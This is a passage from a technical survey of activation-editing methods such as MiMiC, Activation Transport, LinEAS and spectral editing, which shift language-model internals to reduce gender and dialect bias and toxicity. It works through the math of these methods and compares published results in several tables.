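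Matching the full covariances doesn't guarantee mixed neighbourhoods either. For example, one group could have half its activations at −1 and half at 1, while the other has three-quarters at 0, one-eighth at −2 and one-eighth at 2. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so MiMiC would change nothing, but every activation would share its position only with members of its own group.

Singh and colleagues also checked nearest neighbours on 1,000 biographies of men and women. MiMiC mixed the genders more thoroughly than the mean shift did. After MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender label as the biography, close to what a random mixture would give.

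### Gender bias in the Bios data

The models Singh and colleagues tested were already old when they published their results in 2024. BERT and GPT-2 are from 2019 or earlier, and Llama 2 is from 2023. For the Bios test, they trained a new profession classifier on the edited vectors, so it could pick up any gender information the edit left behind.

The table gives the true-positive-rate gap between men and women, followed by the accuracy in predicting professions. "Post-processing" is an earlier method by Xian and colleagues, which did not converge on Llama 2.

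| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 | Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.155 / 79.9% | 0.168 / 67.6% | 0.143 / 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 / 79.7% | 0.093 / 67.0% | 0.133 / 79.5% |
| Post-processing | 0.146 / 74.2% | 0.112 / 62.7% | – |
| Mean shift | 0.141 / 79.7% | 0.094 / 67.0% | 0.139 / 79.7% |
| MiMiC | 0.093 / 78.5% | 0.070 / 66.0% | 0.085 / 78.3% |

MiMiC reduced the gap by about 40% on BERT and Llama 2 and by 58% on GPT-2, while accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The covariance's contribution varied considerably between models. The mean shift alone achieved three-quarters of MiMiC's reduction on GPT-2 but only 7% of it on Llama 2.

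LEACE and the mean shift gave almost the same gaps on every model, and neither equalises the genders within each profession. Matching covariances may help because the spread of each gender's vectors comes partly from differences between professions. Giving men and women the same spread could, for example, bring the vectors of male and female nurses closer together. Singh and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they give a single figure for each combination, without error bars.

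### Dialect bias, where the covariance added nothing

A second experiment used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with sentiment labels taken from the emojis. Singh and colleagues built ten subsets, each with equal numbers of tweets in the two dialects and equal numbers of positive and negative tweets. Across the subsets, the share of African-American English tweets labelled positive rose from 50% to 95%. They moved the Llama 2-7B vectors of Standard American English tweets toward those of African-American English tweets and trained a sentiment classifier on the result.

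Averaged over the ten subsets, the true-positive-rate gap between dialects fell from 0.116 to 0.034 with the mean shift and to 0.042 with MiMiC. The mean shift did better in seven of the ten. The dialects may have differed mainly in their means, which would leave little for covariance matching to correct.

Both edits reduced accuracy more as the data became more skewed. In the most skewed subset, the mean shift cut the gap from 0.193 to 0.069 and MiMiC cut it to 0.086, but accuracy fell from 90.7% to 64.7% with either edit. (These figures come from the appendix; the main text gives different accuracies and describes the effect as moderate.) Some loss is unavoidable, because a classifier could previously predict the sentiment of most tweets from the dialect alone. But the edits also removed real information about sentiment. When 95% of the tweets in one dialect are positive and 95% of those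 in the other are negative, the difference between the dialect means is largely a difference between positive and negative tweets, so matching the means removes information about sentiment as well as dialect.

### Toxicity on GPT-2 large

Singh and colleagues also fitted both maps on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. They then applied the maps to GPT-2 large while it continued harmless prompts for up to 20 tokens.

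The table compares the edits with two methods that train models. DAPT trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. DExperts trains one model on toxic text and another on non-toxic text, then uses them to adjust GPT-2's word choices. The figures for both methods come from earlier work. Jiang, So and colleagues later reprinted the results for MiMiC and the mean shift in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) and added a figure for inference-time intervention (ITI). Singh and colleagues call the toxic fraction "toxic probability". They measured the output's perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL.

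| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxic probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 |
| Mean shift | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 |
| MiMiC | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| ITI | 0.31 | 0.12 | 33.12 |
| DAPT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.27 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.15 |

MiMiC cut the toxic probability by nearly two-thirds and roughly matched DAPT without training a model, but DExperts produced less toxic and more fluent text. MiMiC also made the output more repetitive. The ratio of distinct words to all tokens fell from 0.58 to 0.54, and one sample continuation ends with "climate science science science".

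Singh and colleagues ran MiMiC and the mean shift only at a strength of 1, so a stronger mean shift might have done as well as MiMiC. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested mean shifts on two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. At a strength of 3, the shifts removed 76–85% of the toxicity and raised the median perplexity by about a third. Makarov edited a middle layer and used toxic prompts, so the results aren't directly comparable with those on GPT-2. But they suggest that a fair test of MiMiC would compare the fluency of its text with that of text produced by a mean shift strong enough to reach the same toxicity.

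### Deciding which activations to edit

The proofs assume that MiMiC edits dispreferred activations and leaves preferred ones unchanged. Activations are unlabelled during generation, so the method needs a rule for choosing which to edit. For toxicity, Singh and colleagues edit an activation only if it is closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. They report that this worked better than trained classifiers for controlling generation. For the biographies, they used a small neural network that recognised gender with 96.8% accuracy. That network needs gradient training, so only the map was closed-form in that experiment.

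The nearest-mean rule amounts to a flat boundary halfway between the two means. It takes little compute, but it ignores the covariances that MiMiC matches. In the worked example, the dispreferred point (2, 1) is closer to the preferred mean (3, 1) than to its own mean (0, 0), so the rule would leave it unedited. Even a perfectly estimated map doesn't fully match the two groups if the rule misses some dispreferred activations.

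Singh and colleagues also tried editing every activation. They measured perplexity on the model's output and on WikiText-2, a collection of text from Wikipedia.

| Edit | Activations edited | Toxic probability | Perplexity of output | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Mean shift | Closer to toxic mean | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| Mean shift | All | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
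| MiMiC | Closer to toxic mean | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| MiMiC | All | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

When applied everywhere, MiMiC nearly matched DExperts on toxicity but more than doubled perplexity on WikiText-2, while the mean shift barely changed perplexity. In the worked example, the mean shift moves the preferred group too far but preserves its covariance, whereas MiMiC changes the covariance from diag(1, 4), which was already correct, to diag(1/4, 16). This distortion may explain MiMiC's higher perplexity.

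The mean shift applied everywhere also came close to selective MiMiC, with a toxic probability of 0.11 compared with 0.09. Some of MiMiC's apparent advantage over the selective mean shift may therefore come from making a larger change overall. Selective MiMiC still had lower output perplexity (30.7 compared with 32.4), so matching the covariance probably helped too.

### Fitting on last tokens, editing every token

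Singh and colleagues fitted the toxicity maps on the last token of each comment but applied them at every step of generation. They suggest this mismatch may be one reason their results fall short of the best methods.

The mismatch is a bigger problem for MiMiC than for the mean shift. Suppose that activations in the middle of a sentence differ from those at the end of a comment by a vector c, which is the same for toxic and harmless text. Because c cancels in the difference of means, the mean shift is unaffected. MiMiC, however, moves an activation by

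(μ₊ − μ₋) + (A − I)(h − μ₋)

and adding c to h adds (A − I)c to the movement. This extra push has nothing to do with toxicity. In the worked example, a c of (0, 4) produces an extra push of (0, 4), which is longer than the difference of means itself. The shape of the cloud may also be different in mid-sentence, and then A is the wrong matrix as well.

Makarov measured a similar mismatch in the method of Abdullaev and colleagues, which divides activations into clusters and shifts each token's activation mainly according to the nearest clusters. The released code for toxicity forms four clusters from the average activations of whole texts, then applies the map to single tokens. These averages lie close together and far from any one token, so each token is almost equally distant from all four clusters, and the map behaves much like a plain mean shift. At a strength of 2, the map and a mean shift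 produced identical continuations for about half the prompts.

A version that Makarov fitted on individual tokens did adapt. At a strength of 3, it left 37–39% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. It also used more clusters and favoured the nearest ones more strongly, so fitting on tokens may not explain the improvement.

### Estimating the covariances

A sample covariance matrix computed from n examples can capture variation in at most n − 1 directions. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, Σ₋ therefore has no inverse, and the formula for A cannot be used.

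With only slightly more examples than coordinates, the formula can be computed but is unreliable. *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation* (2026) explains that sampling noise spreads out the estimated variances according to the Marčenko–Pastur law. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, then even with four examples per coordinate (about 16,000 for Llama 2), the estimated variances range from roughly 0.25 to 2.25. The map divides by the square root of these estimates when it whitens the activations, so it would stretch some directions to twice their proper length.

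Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, proved that the error in the estimated map shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples. *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) restates their bound in terms of effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. When a few directions hold most of the variance, the effective rank is low and the map needs fewer examples than the number of coordinates would suggest. But the bound also assumes that no direction has a variance close to zero, which limits how low the effective rank can be.

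Before estimating the transport map, Singh and colleagues compressed the Llama 2 vectors of the biographies to 768 coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. The profession classifier could use the compressed vectors directly. But the model needs all 4,096 coordinates to generate text, so an edit during generation would also have to specify what happens to the directions that were dropped. They tested toxicity only on GPT-2 large, so their results don't show how well MiMiC steers text from a larger model.

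Abdullaev and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the two clusters in each matched pair have equal covariances, which reduces each pair's map to a translation. They think that estimates of full covariance matrices from limited samples are too noisy, and that using these matrices during generation would take too much computation.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate toward a simpler one. Jiang and colleagues used it for their own editing method, which relies on covariances but learns its map by gradient descent. They had fewer than ten answers to each TruthfulQA question, so they pooled the answers to all the questions into one covariance matrix S. They then replaced S with

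βS + (1 − β) diag(S)

where diag(S) keeps only the variances of the individual coordinates and β is between 0 and 1. A smaller β suppresses more of the noise but also discards more of the real correlations between coordinates. If β is zero for both groups, no correlations remain, and A multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of its preferred to its dispreferred standard deviation, as it did in the worked example.

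## Transporting each coordinate separately, layer by layer

Estimating a full covariance matrix takes thousands of examples, but a few dozen are enough for a usable estimate of how much one coordinate varies. Activation Transport (AcT), a family of edits developed by Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple, therefore edits each coordinate separately. Linear-AcT, the main version, gives each coordinate a scale factor and a shift, while Mean-AcT gives it only a shift. Both edit many layers, whereas MiMiC edits one. On two models, both methods cut toxic output by more than three-quarters, and Linear-AcT did no better than Mean-AcT. The scale factor helped slightly with truthfulness, and in one experiment it made the right steering strength easier to find.

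### Fitting a line to sorted values

After averaging over tokens, each text gives one value for each coordinate in a layer. For a single coordinate, the optimal transport map preserves order, sending the smallest dispreferred value to the smallest preferred value, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on. If a < a′ are dispreferred values and b < b′ are preferred values, pairing a with b and a′ with b′ gives a total squared distance that is 2(a′ − a)(b′ − b) lower than pairing a with b′ and a′ with b. Reordering two crossed pairs therefore never increases the total.

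Following this map exactly would mean storing a whole sorted list for every coordinate. Linear-AcT instead fits a straight line to the sorted pairs. Let a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ be the dispreferred values, with mean m₋, and b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ the preferred values, with mean m₊. The line ωa + β should minimise

Σ (bᵢ − ωaᵢ − β)²

1. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m₊ − ωm₋, so the line sends one mean to the other.
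2. With this β, the sum becomes Σ ((bᵢ − m₊) − ω(aᵢ − m₋))².
3. Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives

ω = Σ (aᵢ − m₋)(bᵢ − m₊) / Σ (aᵢ − m₋)²

The denominator is n times the variance of the dispreferred values. The preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues has the preferred values there, which is a misprint. The version published at ICLR has the correct formula.

For example, if the dispreferred values are 0, 2, 4 and 6 and the preferred values are 1, 1, 2 and 4, the correct slope is 10/20 = 0.5 and the intercept is 0.5, so the dispreferred values move to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The misprinted formula gives a slope of 10/6 ≈ 1.67, which spreads the values from −3 to 7 instead of moving them closer together.

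The slope also equals r · s₊/s₋, where s₋ and s₊ are the standard deviations of the two lists and r is the correlation between the sorted lists. If the lists differ only in position and scale, r is 1 and the slope is the ratio of the standard deviations, as in the full Gaussian map when no coordinates are correlated. Otherwise r is below 1 and the edited values are slightly too close together. In the example, r is 0.91, and the edited values have a standard deviation of 1.12, compared with 1.22 for the preferred ones. Rodríguez and colleagues report that most activations have a single peak but that their spread differs between toxic and non-toxic text, and a fitted line suits activations like these.

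The maps are also small. For the edited normalisation layers in Gemma2-2B, two numbers per coordinate take up 0.9 megabytes, while full matrices would need about 1.1 gigabytes.

### What separate lines miss

Because Linear-AcT fits each coordinate on its own, it can't take account of how coordinates vary together.

Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 on both sides, but their correlation is 0.8 among dispreferred activations and −0.8 among preferred ones. If the values are Gaussian, each coordinate taken alone has the same shape on both sides. Both slopes are therefore 1, and Linear-AcT only translates the cloud. The full Gaussian map would multiply the centred activations by

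[[5/3, −4/3], [−4/3, 5/3]]

The dispreferred cloud has variance 1.8 in the direction where both coordinates rise together and 0.2 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. In the preferred cloud, these variances are swapped. The matrix shrinks the dispreferred cloud to a third of its width in the first direction and stretches it threefold in the second.

A dispreferred activation one unit above the dispreferred mean in both coordinates is typical of its group, at about one standard deviation from the mean. Translation moves it to one unit above the preferred mean in both coordinates, which is more than three standard deviations from the mean for the preferred group. The full map moves it to a third of a unit above the preferred mean in both coordinates, which is typical of the preferred group.

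The error from fitting a separate line to each coordinate depends on the axes along which the model's activations are represented. If the axes were instead the sum and difference of these two coordinates, the new coordinates would be uncorrelated in both the source and target distributions, and separate lines would reproduce the full map. Rodríguez and colleagues leave joint distributions to future work and don't compare Linear-AcT with a full-covariance edit such as MiMiC, so their experiments don't measure how much real edits lose by treating coordinates separately.

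### Strength and range

At steering strength λ, Linear-AcT replaces a value h with

(1 − λ)h + λ(ωh + β)

A strength λ of 0 leaves the value unchanged, and a strength of 1 transports it fully. In between, the mean moves a fraction λ of the way. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that this bounded scale is easier to interpret than the multipliers in CAA and ITI, which have no natural upper limit.

For a pure shift, where ω is 1, the limit on strength is only a matter of presentation, because the formula becomes h + λ(m₊ − m₋), the same edit CAA makes at that strength. The limit matters when ω is not 1. With the example's slope of 0.5, a strength of 2 would send every value to the same number, and a strength of 3 would reverse their order.

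The fitted line is also less reliable outside the range of the data. When removing toxicity, AcT therefore edits a coordinate only if its value lies between the smallest and largest dispreferred values seen in fitting, a range called the transport support. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested narrower ranges on Gemma2-2B, down to the middle fifth of the values, and no limit. With Linear-AcT, the full observed range removed the most toxicity among the settings that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. Removing the limit raised perplexity further. They use no limit when adding a concept.

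Because of the limit, the edit is no longer a single affine map, so it can't be merged into the model's weights. The limits also come from averages over whole texts, which vary less than single tokens do, so some tokens in toxic text will probably fall outside them and go unedited.

### Fitting the layers in order

AcT fits the first layer's map, runs the texts through the model with that edit in place, fits the second layer's map to the resulting activations, and so on. Each map therefore accounts for the earlier edits, which it would not do if every map were fitted to the unedited model. The preferred texts also pass through the edited layers, so the earlier maps shift the targets for later ones.

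Rodríguez and colleagues found little difference between fitting the layers sequentially and fitting them all at once. With Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, 0.56% of the text was still toxic after sequential fitting and 0.65% after simultaneous fitting, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points between runs in both cases. On Llama3-8B, the figures were 1.35% and 1.38%.

Ignoring earlier edits may do more harm in the residual stream, which carries every change forward. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) added CAA vectors to the residual stream at every layer of Gemma2-2B, and the MMLU score fell from 53.03 to 26.86, close to chance. On DeepSeek-7B, Wikipedia perplexity rose above 1,000. This is probably because each layer's difference of means includes shifts that began in earlier layers, so adding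 all the vectors applies the same shift many times. AcT's best toxicity results come from editing attention or normalisation outputs, which the model adds to the stream one by one, so there is less duplication.

### Earlier methods as special cases

Rodríguez and colleagues show that many earlier edits also have the form ωh + β. These edits differ in how they set ω and β, and most fix the slope ω at 1.

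| Method | Slope ω | Intercept β |
|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | 1 | Difference from a single pair |
| CAA; ITI in its mean-shift form; Mean-AcT | 1 | m₊ − m₋ |
| ITI-C, a version of ITI | 1 | From a trained linear classifier |
| AurA | Lower for neurons that detect toxic text better | 0 |
| Det-zero | 0 | m₊ |
| Linear-AcT | Fitted | m₊ − ωm₋ |

These methods share a form, but they don't all solve the same problem. With the slope fixed at 1, least squares gives the difference of means, so CAA and Mean-AcT solve a restricted version of Linear-AcT's problem. AurA and ITI-C each follow their own rule. AurA dampens neurons according to how well they separate toxic from non-toxic text.

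### Toxicity: no gain from rescaling

Mean-AcT is the most useful control because Rodríguez and colleagues fit it the same way as Linear-AcT, except that it has no slope. The table gives each method's best site and strength among settings that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. The two toxicity figures come from a classifier and a language model judge, and all results are averages over five runs.

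| Model and edit | Strength | Toxic text, classifier / judge | Wikipedia perplexity | Perplexity of output | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, no edit | – | 4.17% / 13.42% | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| AurA | – | 2.12% / 9.04% | 14.18 | 7.04 | 53.0 |
| ITI-C | 8 | 0.74% / 5.36% | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | 0.54% / 4.10% | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 1 | 0.56% / 4.14% | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3 |
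| Llama3-8B, no edit | – | 5.80% / 15.00% | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
| AurA | – | 1.90% / 8.12% | 9.52 | 6.05 | 65.5 |
| ITI-C | 3 | 1.60% / 6.53% | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7 |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | 1.38% / 5.60% | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 1 | 1.35% / 6.68% | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5 |

On Gemma, rescaling didn't reduce toxicity any further than a plain shift, and it made the text less fluent. Rodríguez and colleagues highlight a 7.5-fold reduction for Linear-AcT, which rescales, but Mean-AcT, which only shifts, achieved 7.7-fold. The MMLU score fell by 1.8 points with Linear-AcT and by 1.5 with Mean-AcT. On Llama, the two edits had almost equal classifier scores, while the judge's scores favored Mean-AcT.

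Linear-AcT preserved output variety slightly better than Mean-AcT. Rodríguez and colleagues measured overlap among 1,000 outputs with Self-BLEU, where lower scores mean more variety. The unedited Gemma scored 0.130, Linear-AcT 0.134 and Mean-AcT 0.140.

Both AcT methods have a clearer advantage over ITI-C, which worked well only at the right site. On Gemma's normalisation outputs, ITI-C left 3.08% of the text toxic even at a strength of 13, and on the MLP outputs it did not reduce toxicity at all. The AcT edits left between 0.54% and 1.30% of the text toxic at every site in Gemma. The choice of site still mattered for AcT on Llama, where editing the MLPs lowered MMLU by 3.4 to 4.6 points and left more than 2% of the text toxic.

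### Truthfulness and concepts: a small gain and a better default

Rescaling helped a little on TruthfulQA. The table gives MC1, MC2 and MMLU scores from Rodríguez and colleagues, who limited the strength of ITI-C to keep its MMLU score close to that of the AcT edits.

| Edit | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.05 / 32.80 / 53.10 | 25.46 / 40.27 / 65.35 |
| ITI-C | 24.53 / 37.06 / 51.39 | 30.11 / 45.41 / 64.71 |
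| Mean-AcT | 25.07 / 38.68 / 51.81 | 32.88 / 48.23 / 64.83 |
| Linear-AcT | 26.00 / 40.17 / 51.47 | 33.22 / 48.69 / 64.78 |

The shift alone accounts for 81% of Linear-AcT's MC1 gain on Gemma and 96% on Llama. The extra 0.93 points on Gemma are well outside the variation between runs, but the extra 0.34 points on Llama are not. The site mattered far more than the slope: on Gemma, Linear-AcT reached 26.00 when it edited all the normalisation layers but only 21.71 on attention outputs. (A summary on Apple's website describes the gains on the two models as "a 4.9x and 7.5x increase", but they are percentage points.)

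Rescaling made the most difference when the aim was to add a topic. Rodríguez and colleagues took 700 sentences about each of seven concepts, such as football and clouds, and 700 sentences about other things. They had Gemma2-2B generate 500 sentences for each concept and strength. With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often at a strength of about 1, where a median of 87% of sentences contained it and the output's perplexity was 8.5. Above 1, the text quickly got worse and the concept became rarer. Mean-AcT peaked at a strength of about 2.5, and ITI-C needed about 5 for a similar result.

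In the football examples, the text changes gradually as the edit gets stronger. The unedited model continues "Once upon a time" with an old man who gathers mushrooms in a forest. With the edit at half strength, the model writes about a woman who plays soccer on Saturdays, and at full strength it writes about the history of watching football on television.

With rescaling, the best strength in this experiment was the natural value of 1, so users would not need to tune the strength. A plain shift sometimes has the same advantage, since Mean-AcT's best toxicity results also came at a strength of 1.

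Full strength is also not a safe default for every model. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) repeated the concept experiment with Linear-AcT at a strength of 1. The concept appeared in 71% of Gemma2-2B's outputs but only 25% of Llama-3.2-3B's. Even on Gemma, Wikipedia perplexity rose from 32 to 91 and MMLU accuracy fell from 54.9% to 46.6%. On Llama they edited the MLPs, where edits had also worked poorly in the toxicity tests on Llama3-8B.

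### Training the maps together

LinEAS, the main method in the 2025 paper by Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, keeps one line per coordinate but learns all the slopes and intercepts together by gradient descent. Its loss sums the squared differences between the sorted edited values and the sorted preferred values in every layer, so training accounts for how each map affects later layers.

Using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, Rodríguez and colleagues reduced toxic text on Gemma2-2B from 4.00% to 0.73% with LinEAS and to 1.60% with Linear-AcT. The gap was smaller on Qwen-7B (1.88% with LinEAS and 2.25% with Linear-AcT), and the two methods tied on DeepSeek-7B. Fitting took 564 seconds for LinEAS and 16 seconds for Linear-AcT. Each method used its own best site, and on Gemma2-2B LinEAS edited twice as many coordinates as Linear-AcT. Joint training may therefore not explain all of the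 difference on that model.

The closed-form maps have a larger weakness when edits are combined. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted separate maps for concepts such as "night" and "elephant". A single Linear-AcT map produced its concept 82% of the time, compared with 73% for LinEAS. When two maps were applied at once, both concepts appeared in the same text only 1.3% of the time with Linear-AcT, compared with up to 19% with LinEAS. Each Linear-AcT map is fitted to the activations of unedited source text, and applying another map first changes those activations.

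### Weighting the examples by influence

Linear-AcT counts every example equally, although some comments in a toxic data set are far more toxic than others. Dixon and colleagues give more weight to the examples that best express the concept. They find them with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one example counted for more in its training. Their method has four steps:

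1. A language model writes prompts with two endings, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. For giraffes, one prompt ends with "an elegant tall", followed by either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". The gradients of the difference in log-probability, averaged over many prompts, give the change in the model's parameters that would make the concept more likely.
2. For each fitting example, they estimate how far extra training on it would push the parameters in that direction. A correction for curvature discounts changes that would disturb the model's predictions on Wikipedia text.
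3. They calculate this score separately for each layer and convert the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. They sort the values and fit a line as before, but an example with a weight of 0.1 now takes up a tenth of its sorted list.

The weights apply to the toxic examples when the edit removes toxicity, and to the target examples when it adds a concept. The slope is still a covariance divided by the variance of the source values, so this weighted edit remains closed-form. It uses gradients to compute the weights but not to train the edit. Dixon and colleagues also applied the weights to LinEAS.

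The table shows the share of outputs that a language-model judge classified as toxic, followed by MMLU accuracy. The prompts come from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, a harder test than RealToxicityPrompts.

| Edit | Gemma2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% / 55.0% | 22.4% / 56.2% |
| Linear-AcT | 9.8% / 52.4% | 19.3% / 51.7% |
| Linear-AcT, weighted | 5.9% / 43.8% | 19.5% / 27.6% |
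| LinEAS | 8.3% / 52.0% | 11.5% / 55.4% |
| LinEAS, weighted | 7.3% / 52.0% | 9.7% / 55.4% |

Weighting made the closed-form edit stronger on Gemma but lowered MMLU accuracy by almost nine points. On Llama, it brought MMLU accuracy close to the level of random guessing without reducing toxicity on these prompts. The trained maps improved modestly on both models with no loss of MMLU accuracy.

The other tasks followed a similar pattern. In the task of adding concepts, weighting raised Linear-AcT's success rate on Gemma only from 70.8% to 72.1%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 46.6% to 26.7%. On Llama, weighting lowered the success rate from 25.1% to 2.9%, and the model's Wikipedia perplexity reached 185,000. For truthfulness, weighting raised Llama's MC1 score from 27.4% to 30.1% with 32 pairs of answers, but lowered it from 28.4% to 26.4% with 1,024.

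One possible cause is that the weights leave too little data. In a test with 1,000 toxic comments, the weighted examples were worth only 10 to 100 equally weighted ones in the middle layers. Slopes fitted to so few examples are noisy. LinEAS can correct for a bad slope in one layer when it trains the others, but the formula can't.

Leaving the first and last layers unedited repaired some of the damage. On Llama, MMLU accuracy recovered to 52.4%, but the judge still rated 20.5% of outputs toxic, so little of the edit's benefit remained. On Gemma, accuracy rose to 46.6% and toxicity to 7.7%, which made the weighted edit less toxic than unweighted Linear-AcT but also less accurate. Dixon and colleagues leave a comparison at equal perplexity or ability to future work, so the weighted edit's lower toxicity on Gemma may simply reflect a stronger edit.

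## Spectral editing: keeping and dropping directions by cross-covariance

Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA), a method by Qiu and colleagues, strengthens some directions within an activation and weakens others without adding a vector, whereas steering vectors and transport maps push activations toward a target. SEA chooses the directions by how neutral activations vary together with preferred and dispreferred ones. The linear version made Llama 2-7B-Chat slightly more truthful but did little for five other models. A non-linear version achieved much larger gains on a bias test but reduced factual recall.

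### The starting point: removing an attribute

SEA builds on spectral attribute removal (SAL), a method from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) for removing information such as gender from a model's vectors. SAL computes the cross-covariance between the vectors and the gender labels, takes its SVD, and projects away the k directions with the largest singular values. It chooses the smallest k for which the first singular value exceeds the (k+1)th by a chosen factor.

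With two classes and data centred on zero, this cross-covariance is a multiple of the difference between the class means. SAL is then the same orthogonal projection that many steering methods use. It lacks the whitening that lets LEACE change the vectors less.

Shao and colleagues tested SAL on 15,000 word vectors, half of them associated with men and half with women. A linear classifier could identify the gender perfectly both before and after SAL removed one direction. Removing a second direction cut its accuracy to 50.2%, about chance. Centred data with two classes would have only one direction to remove, so the first direction here was probably the average word vector. The edited vectors did as well as the originals on word-similarity tests, but non-linear classifiers could still recover some gender information.

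SEA replaces the label in this recipe with the activation of a labelled answer. It also keeps directions associated with preferred answers, rather than only dropping those associated with dispreferred ones.

### Computing the edit

Qiu and colleagues compute a separate edit for each chosen layer:

1. They record the MLP output at the last token for the prompt alone (h) and for the prompt with each answer (h₊ and h₋).
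2. They compute the two cross-covariances, Ω₊ between h and h₊, and Ω₋ between h and h₋.
3. They take the SVD of each matrix. The first left singular vector of Ω₊ is the direction in the neutral activations that varies most strongly with some direction in the preferred ones. Each later vector does the same at right angles to those before it.
4. They set a threshold K, such as 99.8%, and find the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values make up at least that share of the total. This gives one cut-off for Ω₊ and another for Ω₋.
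5. Let Q₊ and Q₋ be the projections onto the top directions of Ω₊ and Ω₋. During inference, SEA makes two copies of each activation z. The first, Q₊z, keeps only the top directions shared with preferred answers. The second, (I − Q₋)z, drops the top directions shared with dispreferred answers.
6. SEA adds the copies and rescales each coordinate so that its sum of squares over all tokens in the text is the same as before.

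Before rescaling, the sum is

z + Q₊z − Q₋z

SEA leaves a direction unchanged if it belongs to both top sets or to neither. It doubles directions that appear only in the preferred set and removes those that appear only in the dispreferred set, with intermediate effects where the sets partly overlap. Two answers to the same prompt have much in common, so SEA probably leaves most of the top directions unchanged.

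The calculation never inverts a matrix. It can therefore use fewer examples than there are coordinates, which the full Gaussian map can't.

SEA also cannot detect a constant shift between dispreferred and preferred activations. In the idealised case where every preferred activation equals its dispreferred partner plus the same vector, the difference of means is exactly the right edit. But if the neutral activations have mean zero, Ω₊ and Ω₋ are identical, and SEA changes nothing. Qiu and colleagues assume mean-zero activations, although the steps they list don't include subtracting the mean.

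### Two small cases

Suppose activations have two coordinates and SEA keeps one direction from each SVD. If both matrices have the same top direction u, the first projection keeps the part of z along u, and the second keeps the part perpendicular to u. The two parts add up to z, so the edit does nothing, however strongly activations along u vary with the preferred answers.

Now suppose that the top preferred direction is the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 and the top dispreferred direction is (1, 0). The two projections and their sum are

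[[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]] = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]]

The table shows this matrix applied to a two-token text, and the result after rescaling. The last column shows what would happen if SEA rescaled each token separately.

| Original activation | Sum of projections | Rescaled over both tokens | Rescaled alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (3.33, 0.37) | (4, 1) |
| (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (2.22, 2.21) | (0, 2) |

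The summed matrix scales one direction by 1 + sin θ and the perpendicular direction by 1 − sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two top directions. Here θ is 45 degrees, so the factors are about 1.71 and 0.29.

### Why the rescaling matters

The sum of the projections is linear, but the rescaling factor for each coordinate depends on the text. The same activation can therefore move to different places in different texts, as (4, −1) does in the example. This means "Linear SEA" is not strictly a linear map and cannot be merged into the model's weights as it stands.

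For a single token, rescaling returns every coordinate to its original size, so the edit can only flip signs. A model generating text normally processes the prompt in one pass and then one new token at a time. The instructions for Qiu and colleagues' released code select a rescaling option called "l2_norm" and use a standard text-generation function, but they don't specify how the code computes the rescaling factor for a single new token. If the code computes it from only the tokens in the current pass, the edit can only flip signs after the prompt has been processed.

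Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because the model processes the question and a candidate answer together. The factor in the published formula is computed over every token in that text, so the edit to an early token depends on later ones. Language models normally can't use later tokens when processing earlier ones, and the effect on the scores is unclear.

### Truthfulness: about twenty more questions

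Qiu and colleagues computed the projections from the factual and hallucinated answers in HaluEval and tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA. One appendix lists BBQ as the source of the pairs, but the main text and the file names in the code list HaluEval. Besides ITI, the table includes two methods that adjust the model's word choices. DoLa contrasts the predictions of different layers, and ICD steers away from the words that the model is likely to produce when prompted to hallucinate.

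| Method | MC1 | MC2 | Truthful and informative answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.96 | 54.68 | 33.29 | 4.90 |
| SEA, last 4 layers | 38.31 | 55.27 | 35.25 | 5.08 |
| SEA, last 21 layers | 39.41 | 57.15 | 33.66 | 5.93 |
| ITI | 37.01 | 54.66 | – | 5.82 |
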